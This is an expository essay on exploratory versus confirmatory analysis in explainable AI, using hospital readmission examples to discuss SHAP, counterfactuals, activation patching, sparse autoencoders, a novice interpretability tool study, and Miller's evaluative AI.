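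Thirteen data scientists tried Divisi on a survey of airline passengers. Four had expected flight delays to be a major source of dissatisfaction, but the search more often turned up poor ratings for Wi-Fi, gate location and online boarding. Exploration is meant to uncover surprises like this, but five of the 13 wondered whether some features appeared by chance or through spurious correlations. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn that testing too many subgroups can produce false positives. To reduce the risk, Divisi makes its initial list of subgroups from one part of the data and displays results from another. But users then re-rank and edit the subgroups while looking at the second part. They have therefore used both parts to choose a favourite, and a proper test of it would need a third.

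False leads are tolerable if someone will test them later. If the data scientist let her first test flag 20% of the harmless groups, it would catch about 94% of the real problems, although 80% of her findings would be false. She could then retest the findings at a 1% false-positive rate, using about 50% more new patients to keep the power at 80%. That would leave her with 7.5 real findings and 0.4 false ones, compared with 6.4 and 0.5. Lange and colleagues similarly describe researchers who explore as trying not to miss anything that might work, and researchers who confirm as insisting on few false positives.

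In exploratory analysis, a missed pattern is harder to correct than a false lead, because nobody retests a group that was never identified. The average in a partial dependence plot can hide opposite effects, so someone exploring should prefer a version that draws a separate curve for each patient, even if the plot is cluttered.

### What confirmation asks for

The clinician noticed that a Friday discharge often added a few points to the score, which gave her an idea to test. To confirm it, she needs five things, and the table shows how each one applies to her idea.

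| Requirement | In the Friday check |
|---|---|
| A named hypothesis | Changing the day from Tuesday to Friday, and nothing else, raises the model's score by at least 2 points on average. |
| A stated rival | Friday patients are sicker, and the model responds to their illness rather than to the day. |
| Evidence that could count against the hypothesis | The scores of Tuesday patients whom she hasn't looked at barely move when the data scientist changes the day to Friday. |
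| A control | The data scientist also changes the day to Wednesday, in case any change of day moves the score. |
| An error rate | If the true average is below 2 points, the check has at most a 5% chance of supporting the hypothesis. |

The error rate lets other people rely on the answer. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on decisions and conclusions*, explains that Tukey thought scientists could draw conclusions only if they had a suitably low risk both of announcing an effect that doesn't exist and of missing one that does. Even when both risks are low, some conclusions will turn out to be wrong.

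The clinician might think that she could skip the experiment and look at SHAP charts for new patients. Whether that would work depends on a detail of the method that the chart may not mention. Imagine that half the patients go home on a Friday, that all of them take many medicines, and that nobody else does. The model ignores the day and gives 34% to people on many medicines and 18% to everyone else, so the average is 26%. One version of SHAP infers the inputs that it hasn't brought in yet from the ones that it has. Knowing that it is Friday, it infers many medicines and expects 34%, exactly as it does when it knows about the medicines. Averaging over the two orders gives

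$$\phi_{\text{Friday}}=\tfrac12(34-26)+\tfrac12(34-34)=4,\qquad \phi_{\text{medicines}}=4$$

The day gets 4 points although the model never uses it. Another version fills in the missing inputs with values from random patients. Setting only the day to Friday then leaves the expected output at 26%, so the day gets 0 points and the medicines get all 8.

Both versions are useful for exploration. The first shows that Fridays are associated with high scores, which might be worth knowing. But it would give Friday a positive score whether the clinician's hypothesis or its rival was true, so it can't distinguish between them. An explanation used for confirmation has to differ depending on which hypothesis is true. It can also be very narrow. A single average difference with its margin of error would answer the clinician's question, without scores for the other inputs.

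### Explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses

Scientists who build predictive models are in a similar position to the clinician. In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) describe three ways explanations can help these scientists explore.

Researchers can use explanations to find out what a model represents. Zednik and Boelsen discuss Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts diseases from medical records. Its predictions might track causes of disease, or they might reflect that doctors test some kinds of patients more often. SHAP can show whether a prediction of type 2 diabetes depends mostly on weight and family background or on factors that Zednik and Boelsen regard as poor reasons, such as age. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the output, can show whether a skin cancer model responds to the cancer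 or to freckles. Sometimes a heatmap highlights a feature that nobody had connected with the disease, which gives researchers a new hypothesis.

The second use starts from counterfactuals. If Deep Patient predicted a lower risk of diabetes for an overweight patient only when he both lost weight and didn't have sleep apnoea, researchers could investigate whether excess weight leads to diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen acknowledge that this case is hypothetical.

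Their remaining use is in cognitive science, where a description of how a network performs a task can serve as a hypothesis about how the brain performs it. Their example is a real study by Cichy and colleagues, who showed 118 images of objects to people in brain scanners and to a neural network trained to recognise objects. For each pair of images, they measured how different the responses were, which gave a 118-by-118 table for every layer of the network and for various places and times in the brain. By comparing the tables, they found that the network's layers resembled the stages of human visual processing. The comparison also suggested that the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, plays a role in recognising objects.

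The most concrete example uses a technique from neuroscience, and the medical examples mostly show what explanations could do. None of them shows how often leads from explanations turn out to be right, so researchers can't tell whether a lead from SHAP is closer in reliability to one of the data scientist's 17.5 flagged groups, of which nearly half are real, or to one of the original 200, of which only 5% are.

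### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Creatinine adds 0.25 in log-odds to the 81-year-old's score. This figure can support some claims about creatinine much better than others.

| Claim | What the +0.25 contributes | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses creatinine | Strong evidence, if the method gives 0 to inputs that the model ignores | Change the creatinine in patients' records and run the model again |
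| Patients with raised creatinine come back more often | Some evidence, if the model predicts well | Count readmissions among new patients with raised and normal creatinine |
| Raised creatinine causes readmission | A lead | Treat the cause of the raised creatinine in some patients but not others, and compare readmissions |

The hospital's records could link creatinine with readmission for at least two reasons. Poor kidney function may make people ill again after they go home, or doctors may watch these patients more closely and call them back for problems they would have missed in others. If the records are the same in both cases, training produces the same model and SHAP gives the same +0.25. The score is equally probable under both accounts, so it can't favour either. New data of the same kind helps rule out a chance link, but it can't show which account is right, however many patients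 the hospital adds.

The causal claim is probably false on both accounts, since a high creatinine level is mainly a sign of kidney trouble. A doctor who lowered the reading without helping the kidneys would lower the man's score but probably not improve his health.

Zednik and Boelsen agree that SHAP can't establish causes, but they are more hopeful about counterfactuals. They call counterfactuals "perfect guides" to what would change a credit score when a bank's model determines who gets a good one, but "imperfect guides" in science, where the model may be false. Both cases arise at the hospital. If it flags patients above 30%, the counterfactual that average creatinine would have put the man at 29% is a reliable guide to the flag, since the model's output determines who gets one, but a poor guide to whether he will come back.

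Even this overstates what counterfactuals can show in science. Zednik and Boelsen suggest that if changing one factor changes the model's prediction while everything else stays the same, researchers might infer that the relationship is causal. But "everything else" includes only the model's other inputs, and the prediction would change in the same way if the model had learned a mere correlation. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain very well, so even a perfectly accurate model would produce the counterfactual that a higher reading would have meant less rain. The later published version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), claims only that explanations can identify starting points for investigating potentially causal relationships.

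### Whether exploration starts from nothing

Feest and Devezer think the usual contrast between exploratory and confirmatory analysis misdescribes exploration. They criticise the 2012 paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues for defining exploration by the lack of a hypothesis fixed in advance, as if hypotheses came from data alone. Explorers normally know something about the territory, and an Arctic expedition needs a plan and equipment. Feest and Devezer also see no reason to expect a misused significance test to lead to discoveries just because it is labelled exploratory. They also object that the contrast lets people report only the patterns they like, whereas Tukey wanted exploration to describe what is stable in the data as well as what is striking.

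They instead describe exploration as systematically mapping an unfamiliar area. Researchers vary the conditions of an experiment or the settings of a model one after another, often before it is clear which concepts fit the subject. Theory can guide this work, which may extend over many projects.

Some of this criticism applies to the example of the 200 groups, which takes the list of groups as given. Suppose a clinician who knows the wards removes 100 groups because she can't imagine why the model would be wrong about them, and none of the 10 real problems is among them. The first test then flags 8 real problems and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false instead of 54%. Feest and Devezer cite a similar idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who thought a pattern deserved attention only if there was a reasonable chance that someone could explain it. But the clinician might also remove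 a real problem that nobody can explain yet.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when they know the results are exploratory. If the data scientist had found the same 8 real problems by testing only 20 groups, 10 of them harmless, she would have had only 0.5 false findings on average. A colleague who sees the findings but not the number of groups can't tell a list that is 6% false from one that is 54% false. An explanation for exploratory analysis should therefore come with a record of what the search covered, including where it found nothing.

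Feest and Devezer also worry that existing data may not cover the relevant conditions. The hospital's records have no field for whether a patient lives up three flights of stairs, so no SHAP chart will list the stairs among the reasons for a score. The data scientist can explore the model itself more systematically by inventing patients and varying their age and creatinine together over the whole range. This resembles the varying of conditions that Feest and Devezer have in mind, but someone still has to ask the patients to learn about the stairs.

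These criticisms change what good exploration looks like, but they don't remove the need for fresh evidence. Feest and Devezer explicitly leave aside whether reanalysing old data can confirm a new hypothesis. They do say that data can confirm an honest researcher's hypothesis whether or not the researcher preregistered it (published a dated plan beforehand).

### Analyses that move back and forth

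In practice, people switch between the modes all the time, and Gelman denies that there are two. On his view, both compare data with what someone would expect under a model. The Friday scores surprised the clinician only because she had assumed that the day wouldn't matter. According to Gelman, exploration differs only in using graphs instead of numbers and often leaving the model unstated. He advises people to state it, since clear assumptions make problems easier to find. He also wants them to plot after fitting a model, not just before.

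Gelman would also object to testing each of the 200 groups separately. He prefers partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on the least certain estimates. Say that the model seems to be 6 points too high for one group, with a standard error of 3, which is just enough to pass a test at the 5% level. If the real errors typically vary by about 2 points between groups, partial pooling reduces the estimate to

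$$6\times\frac{2^2}{2^2+3^2}\approx 1.8\ \text{points}$$

The data scientist would then be much less excited about the group. Partial pooling can remove many false leads without fresh data, but only among the groups she includes in the analysis. It can't correct for the dozens of other groupings she glanced at and dropped.

Gelman is right that the same plot can serve exploratory or confirmatory analysis, but its value as evidence depends on how the analyst came to draw it. If the clinician got her hypothesis from the Friday pattern in forty charts, those charts can't also test it, but she can test it by checking for the same pattern in the next forty.

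To handle mixed cases, Lange and colleagues treat exploration and confirmation as the ends of a continuum. In one of their own studies, they examined whether genetic and other molecular data improve predictions of cancer survival. They chose the question, the datasets and many of the methods in advance but had to make other decisions along the way, and a follow-up study showed that such decisions could considerably affect the results. They place the original study in a middle category that Tukey called rough confirmatory analysis.

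The label "exploratory" or "confirmatory" applies more exactly to each claim and its evidence than to the whole analysis. *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022) reports that Rubin and Donkin define the terms in roughly this way, distinguishing planned tests of hypotheses stated beforehand from unplanned tests of hypotheses that came afterwards. Lange and colleagues similarly advise researchers to label each part of a mixed study.

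The reply works well when a confirmatory analysis turns up something new. Suppose the data scientist runs the Friday check and finds an average rise of 3 points, but also notices a rise of 7 points among patients over 80. The check confirms the claim about Fridays in general. The claim about older patients is only a lead, even though it comes from the same analysis of the same data. If the average rise had been 1 point, she couldn't have confirmed the hypothesis by deleting "at least 2 points" from it, because the weaker claim would have been a new one.

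The exploratory or confirmatory label is harder to apply when two people make the same claim from the same data. A colleague in another hospital may have predicted the Friday effect because her own hospital's model has one. The forty charts could test her prediction but not the clinician's claim. Although the charts are equally likely to mislead either of them, the clinician would have reported whichever pattern stood out, so she had many chances to be fooled, while her colleague had only one. The label therefore has to reflect how each person arrived at the claim, which readers can't see from the chart.

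People seldom supply this history. Lange and colleagues examined 115 recent articles that tested statistical methods. None described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one explicitly stated its hypotheses. Lange and colleagues endorse the advice of Drude and colleagues to treat research as exploratory unless it is explicitly labeled confirmatory. The hospital could adopt the same rule for explanations, so that a SHAP chart without a dated hypothesis would count as exploratory.

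The rule would be too strict for some claims about the model. If the data scientist changes the day on the 81-year-old's record to Friday and the score goes from 34% to 36%, she knows that the model uses the day of discharge, provided that it always gives the same output for the same record. A single case is enough to show that the day can make a difference, so the observation that gave her the idea also proves it. She needs fresh patients only if she claims that Fridays usually raise the score. To say whether Fridays should raise it, she needs to know which patients came back.

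## Exploring and testing hypotheses about a model's internals

The hospital's data scientist can change the day of discharge on one record to show that her model uses it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability run similar tests by changing the numbers inside a network. Most of the work described here concerns language models, which predict how a text continues.

### What happens inside a language model

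A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then revises every list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token after one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to give each possible next token a score called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the text is "The Colosseum is in the city of", a good model gives "Rome" the highest logit.

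Nobody can tell what an activation represents just by looking at its numbers. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. For example, they might collect activations from 1,000 sentences about landmarks, label each sentence by whether the landmark is in Italy, and train the probe on 800 of them. If the probe gets most of the other 200 right, the activations contain information about the country. But the model may not use this information, just as a hospital's model may ignore the phone numbers in patients' records even though someone could guess the patients' home towns from them.

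### Activation patching

Researchers can investigate what a model uses through activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and seeing whether the output changes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, demonstrate this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and a second prompt that replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". They ran the first prompt and saved the activation for "Tower" at layer 20. Then they ran the second prompt, using the saved activation to replace the layer 20 activation for "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

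Ablation, an older technique, sets activations to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation can carry several facts at once, such as that the text is in English, that it states where something is, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation removes all of them. Patching in the activation from a prompt about another landmark changes only the landmark, and patching in one from an Italian translation changes only the language.

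Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways of using activation patching. In exploratory patching, researchers usually change one component at a time across the model to find the parts involved in a task. In confirmatory patching, they check whether a proposed circuit, a set of components they think is responsible for the behaviour, covers everything the task needs.

| | Exploratory sweep | Confirmatory test |
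|---|---|---|
| What changes | One component at a time | Everything outside the proposed circuit, all at once |
| Prompts | Pairs that differ in one narrow respect | A wide range that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle |
| Measure | Continuous, preferably the logit difference | Can be simpler, such as the share of correct answers |
| Result to look for | The output changes | The output stays the same |

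The measure matters more in a sweep because most components contribute only a little. Let Δ be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and suppose that it is −5 for the Colosseum prompt and +5 for the Eiffel Tower prompt. If a patch moves the Colosseum prompt to −1, its effect is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{Colosseum}}}{\Delta_{\text{Eiffel}}-\Delta_{\text{Colosseum}}}=\frac{-1-(-5)}{5-(-5)}=0.4$$

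The patch has moved the output 40% of the way to "Paris", but the top answer is still "Rome", so a count of correct answers would not show the change. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that broke the model and left the two cities with equal logits would score 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

### Components a sweep can miss

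A sweep can also go wrong because components depend on each other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron then combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

Researchers can test each component of this circuit by noising or denoising. In noising, they run the model on "Nobel Peace" and replace one component's activations at a time with those from a pair of random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so they find both. In denoising, they run the model on the random words and insert activations from "Nobel Peace", again one component at a time. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head doesn't, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace", so they miss the head.

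Denoising works better than noising when either of two components can produce the answer alone, because noising only one leaves the other able to produce it. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which researchers disrupted a component and other parts of the model made up for about 70% of the loss, so the component seemed less than a third as important as it was.

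### Testing a proposed circuit

Suppose a sweep suggests that a circuit of 12 components looks up a landmark's city. To test this, researchers could prompt the model about 200 landmarks, each time replacing the activations of every component outside the circuit with activations from prompts about other landmarks. If the model still names the right city almost every time, the 12 components are enough for the task. If it fails, the circuit is missing something.

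The 200 landmarks should be new, for the same reason that the data scientist needed new patients to retest her flagged groups. Heimersheim and Nanda define the two modes by what researchers patch, and they don't discuss this.

A circuit that is too big can also pass the test easily. The whole model would pass perfectly, since nothing would be left to corrupt. Researchers therefore have to consider a circuit's size as well as its score. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, recovering 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. The comparison is complicated by components that lower the score of the right answer. Researchers who find half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to have explained everything. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

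A circuit that passes the test may still work differently from how the researchers think, because the test shows which components matter but not what information they pass on. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests hypotheses about that information. Researchers replace activations inside the circuit with activations from other prompts, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if their hypothesis is true.

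The hypothesis about the Nobel circuit is that the head passes on only the word "Nobel". The researchers could therefore replace what the head sends to the neuron with what it sends when the prompt is "Nobel laureate", and replace what the neuron receives directly from "Peace" with what it receives from "world Peace". The neuron would then get its two inputs from two different prompts, neither of which should lead to "Prize". If the model still completes the original prompt with "Prize", the result supports the hypothesis. If it doesn't, at least one of the original inputs carried other information that affected the answer.

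A vague hypothesis is less likely to fail. If the researchers said only that the head passes on "something about the prompt", they would have no reason to call any two prompts equivalent, so they would have nothing to swap.

### What the Eiffel Tower patch establishes

The change from "Rome" to "Paris" shows that, for these two prompts, the layer-20 activation for "Tower" carries enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same place matters for another pair of landmarks.

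It also doesn't show that layer 20 looks up the city. The activation there already includes the results of all the earlier layers, so the lookup might have happened at layer 8. And because patching reveals only what differs between two prompts, this pair can't show how the model produces a city rather than, say, a country. The answer to both prompts is a city, so any components that handle that part of the task would do the same thing in both runs.

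The patch revealed something that reading the activation wouldn't have. Lincroft and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step early to show which tokens an activation is closest to. For the "Tower" activation, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Someone who had read only this list might have predicted that the patched model would answer "France".

### Patching practice since 2024

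Sweeps have become more automated. ACDC, a method from 2023, searches for circuits by repeatedly removing the connections whose patching has the least effect. Patching every connection separately is slow, so newer methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Researchers can now compare the methods on a shared benchmark, MIB. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the gradient-based method EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average.

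Confirmatory tests can now be stricter. Most tests of a circuit replace activations in the rest of the model with those from a limited set of prompts, with averages or with zeros. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every activation that a continuous range of inputs could produce. The proof rules out exceptions that the other tests could miss, but only within the chosen range.

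Older criticisms of patching still apply. *IBCircuit* (2026) objects that patching treats components as independent and often inserts activations the model is unlikely to produce itself. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends trying several sets of corrupted prompts, much as Heimersheim and Nanda did, and notes that researchers still have no standard way to record and audit such choices. So readers often can't tell how many prompt pairs researchers tried before finding one that worked.

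### Searching for concepts nobody has named

To train a probe or write a pair of prompts, researchers have to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest concepts that they hadn't thought of. It is a small network that re-describes each activation **x** as a longer list **z**, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from **z**. One common version learns by minimising

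$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation **x̂** and the second pushes the entries of **z** towards zero. Other versions keep only the K largest entries. Researchers call the entries features. They hope that each feature stands for a single concept, because a text usually involves few of all the concepts there are. To label a feature, they typically give a language model some texts that activate it and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common.

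*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large comparisons in which SAEs did badly. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even when data was scarce or the labels contained errors. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than an SAE at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Prompting and finetuning were also better at steering, which means getting the model to include a chosen concept in its response. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

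Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept somebody has already specified. Probes have an advantage on such tasks, since an SAE's features can't contain more information than the activations they come from. But probes can't list concepts that nobody has specified, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for this, even if they are worse with known concepts.

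One of their main examples is Movva and colleagues' study of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several methods that don't use an SAE, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues examined how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line. This suggested that the model chose the rhyme in advance, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on its internals.

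The hospital could follow the headline study. The data scientist would train an SAE on discharge notes and look for features that correlate with readmission among patients with the same score. Suppose one feature is labeled "nobody at home to cook". She could then set the SAE aside, have someone check new notes for that concept, and count how many of the patients it applies to are readmitted. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that once researchers have a concept in words, they can annotate the data for it directly, so an unreliable feature does less harm than it would in a probe. The notes have to be new to rule out a chance correlation as well as a bad label.

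### How good the evidence for discovery is

The contrast between known and unknown concepts isn't enough to show that SAEs are good at discovery, because they might be worse than other methods for both kinds of concept. The relevant evidence comes from studies that compare SAEs with other methods on the same search, but Peng and colleagues don't say how large the advantage was in the headline study.

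*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares an SAE method with methods that use language models. Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the 113-task comparison whose results were unfavorable to SAEs. In one test, the researchers hid 10 texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the patterns, while a language model that read the texts found them in only some shuffles of the data. In another test, they looked for differences between AI models' answers to the same prompts. The SAE method found larger differences on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE method's advantage was clearer when they compared one model with several others than when they compared two.

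For example, the SAE method suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. A language model judge found a gap of 20 percentage points. The judge read the same answers that had produced the hypothesis, so it could catch a wrong label but not a chance pattern. Chance is very unlikely to explain a 20-point gap over 1,000 prompts, but a gap of two or three points from the same search would need to be tested on new prompts.

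The evidence that SAEs steer poorly is now weaker. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), SAEs steered about as well as a finetuning method from the Wu study after the researchers changed how they labelled the features. Poor labels may explain part of the earlier failure. This doesn't weaken the case for using SAEs to explore, but it suggests that a feature's label needs checking before anyone relies on the feature for anything else.

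### Different features from the same data

An SAE starts training from random numbers, which affect the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set these numbers. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the two SAEs were closely similar in both how they detect it and how they use it to rebuild activations. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger.

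Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but does not provide a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

An explorer's main danger is missing something. If the data scientist's SAE has no feature for patients who live alone, she can't conclude that living alone is unrelated to readmission, because another seed might have produced one. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, each with 32,768 features, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Across all nine, about 103,000 features appeared only once, three times as many as a single SAE contains. Some of them would be hard to interpret, but training several SAEs seems to widen a search with little extra compute.

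*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that different runs can recover the same region of activation space without recovering the same individual features, much as two people might divide the same town into different neighbourhoods. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability varied with the number of features each SAE could use at once. About 64% of features were stable across seeds when the limit was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single run also predicted which features would be stable, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. If this holds for other models, researchers could tell which features are likely to reappear without doing a second run.

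Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about stability in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn texts into numerical representations. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, mostly yielded no shared features. Kenny Peng is the lead author of both this paper and the position paper. The main tests suggest that SAEs repeatedly find many common concepts. They don't overturn the results on random seeds, because they vary SAE size and training data instead.

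SAEs may miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still reconstructed the activations fairly well. If the same is true of real text, the data scientist is more likely to find a pattern that affects a tenth of her patients than one that affects a handful.

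Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping key parts of the SAEs at, or close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well labels describe the features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They also did about as well as normal SAEs when researchers used the features to edit the model's outputs. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a feature of the model itself.

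How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about the model. Researchers can test "Headlines about protests get more clicks" on new headlines, whatever the feature's origin. Testing "The model plans its rhymes" requires an intervention on the model, like the one Lindsey and colleagues carried out. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test how well SAEs help researchers discover hypotheses, and it would be useful to know whether the partly random SAEs would have suggested equally good ones about the headlines.

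### Novices looking inside a model

Everyone in these studies was a researcher. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a website for people with little or no AI expertise, where users patch a model by dragging an activation from one prompt to another. Before designing it, they ran a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook and then explored their own questions.

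Nine of the ten students who completed the workshop found signs of something potentially interesting. One was curious about gender stereotypes and entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". At several intermediate layers, "steward" ranked highly, before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions about general trends". Another made more variations of a prompt than they could read. The students could write single prompts without much trouble but struggled to design experiments that would show whether a finding held more generally. Several also wanted a way to test whether the model used what the logit lens showed, which is one reason PatchLens includes patching.

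In the main study, 61 people without a formal background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that teaches how language models are built.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts of their own, in total | 211 | 27 |
| Average score on 13 knowledge questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
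| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in knowledge is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so PatchLens probably didn't teach these facts much better and may have taught them worse. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly.

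Part of the large difference in prompts comes from how the tools work. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one of your own in each unit. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nearly all of its users' prompts only added words to that sentence. PatchLens users often kept the form of a tutorial question and changed the content. For example, one participant took a prompt about a favourite colour, which the tutorial used to show that the model has access only to what is in the text, and rewrote it about a favourite pet.

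These results suggest that AI novices can explore a model's internals if the tool is easy to use and shows them what a good question looks like. They are much weaker evidence that novices can confirm a hypothesis, because Lincroft and colleagues counted the prompts people wrote but did not measure whether anyone made a prediction and tested it. PatchLens also limits patching to one activation and one pair of prompts at a time, which keeps it simple but rules out a full sweep or a test of a whole circuit. When a patch has no effect, a beginner may not be able to tell whether the hypothesis was wrong, the prompts were badly chosen or the tool was broken.

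The students' difficulty may have had more to do with analysis expertise than with AI expertise, since designing a fair test takes similar skills whether the subject is a language model or a hospital ward. The study had no comparison group of experts, so we can't tell how much either kind of expertise would have helped. But a tool could supply some of the missing expertise. For example, it could have the student with the pilot prompt enter a prediction and a list of 50 occupations before seeing any results. It could then run them all, run a control prompt with pairs such as "hot: cold" in place of the gendered pairs, and report how often a stereotyped word appeared in each case.

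## Whether people should form a hypothesis before seeing the AI's answer

Asking the student for a prediction before showing the results would stop the results from shaping the prediction. An AI's recommendation can also shape a clinician's judgement, so designers of medical tools have to decide what the clinician should see and when.

Suppose a woman returns to the hospital short of breath two weeks after discharge. The clinician suspects heart failure, but pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung could also explain the symptoms. One kind of tool would recommend a diagnosis and explain it, such as "Pneumonia, because of the fever and the cough." Another would let the clinician name heart failure and then list the evidence for and against it, without recommending a diagnosis. Miller (2023) calls the second design evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*

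Miller compares the two designs to friends who help you with hard decisions. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you reasons for and against it. When he asked an audience to choose, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people often like explanations that don't help them, so the vote is weak evidence about which friend leads to better decisions.

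### Miller's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People often ignore an AI's recommendations, or follow them even when they are wrong.
2. Explaining the recommendations has done little to fix this, largely because people don't engage with the explanations.
3. People make hard decisions by thinking of a few hypotheses and judging how plausible each one is. Good decision-makers look for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it.
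4. An explained recommendation disrupts this process, because it supplies one hypothesis with a case for it and takes away the person's control over which hypotheses to examine.
5. So a tool should provide evidence about the hypotheses a person is considering, instead of a recommendation.

Miller acknowledges that the second step rests mostly on low-stakes experiments with lay people, though he cites some exceptions. The third draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of how people reason from a surprising observation to its likely cause, and on studies of expert decision-makers by Klein and colleagues. Miller adds that a clinician given a recommendation and an explanation has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and whether the tool's reasoning is sound, and that the explanation mainly helps with judging the tool's reasoning.

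This is why the recommendation design suits someone without a hypothesis better than someone who has one. If a clinician suspects heart failure and the tool recommends pneumonia, she learns why it recommended pneumonia and perhaps why it didn't recommend heart failure. She doesn't learn what evidence supports heart failure or how it compares with a clot. If the tool recommends heart failure, she gets support for what she already believed and no reasons to doubt it.

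The designs differ much less for yes-or-no questions than when there are at least three hypotheses. The signed scores behind the 81-year-old's 34% readmission risk already show what raises and lowers that risk, and evidence that he will be readmitted is also evidence against his staying well. A chart of those scores without the 34% would be close to evaluative AI.

Miller limits his proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. The agency caller with a long list of patients would still be better off with a recommendation. Evaluative AI can also suggest some of the hypotheses. In Miller's sketch of a tool for skin cancer, the system highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor chooses which to examine.

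### The weight of evidence

A tool like this has to measure how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis. One measure is the weight of evidence, which goes back to I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h\mid e)=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}$$

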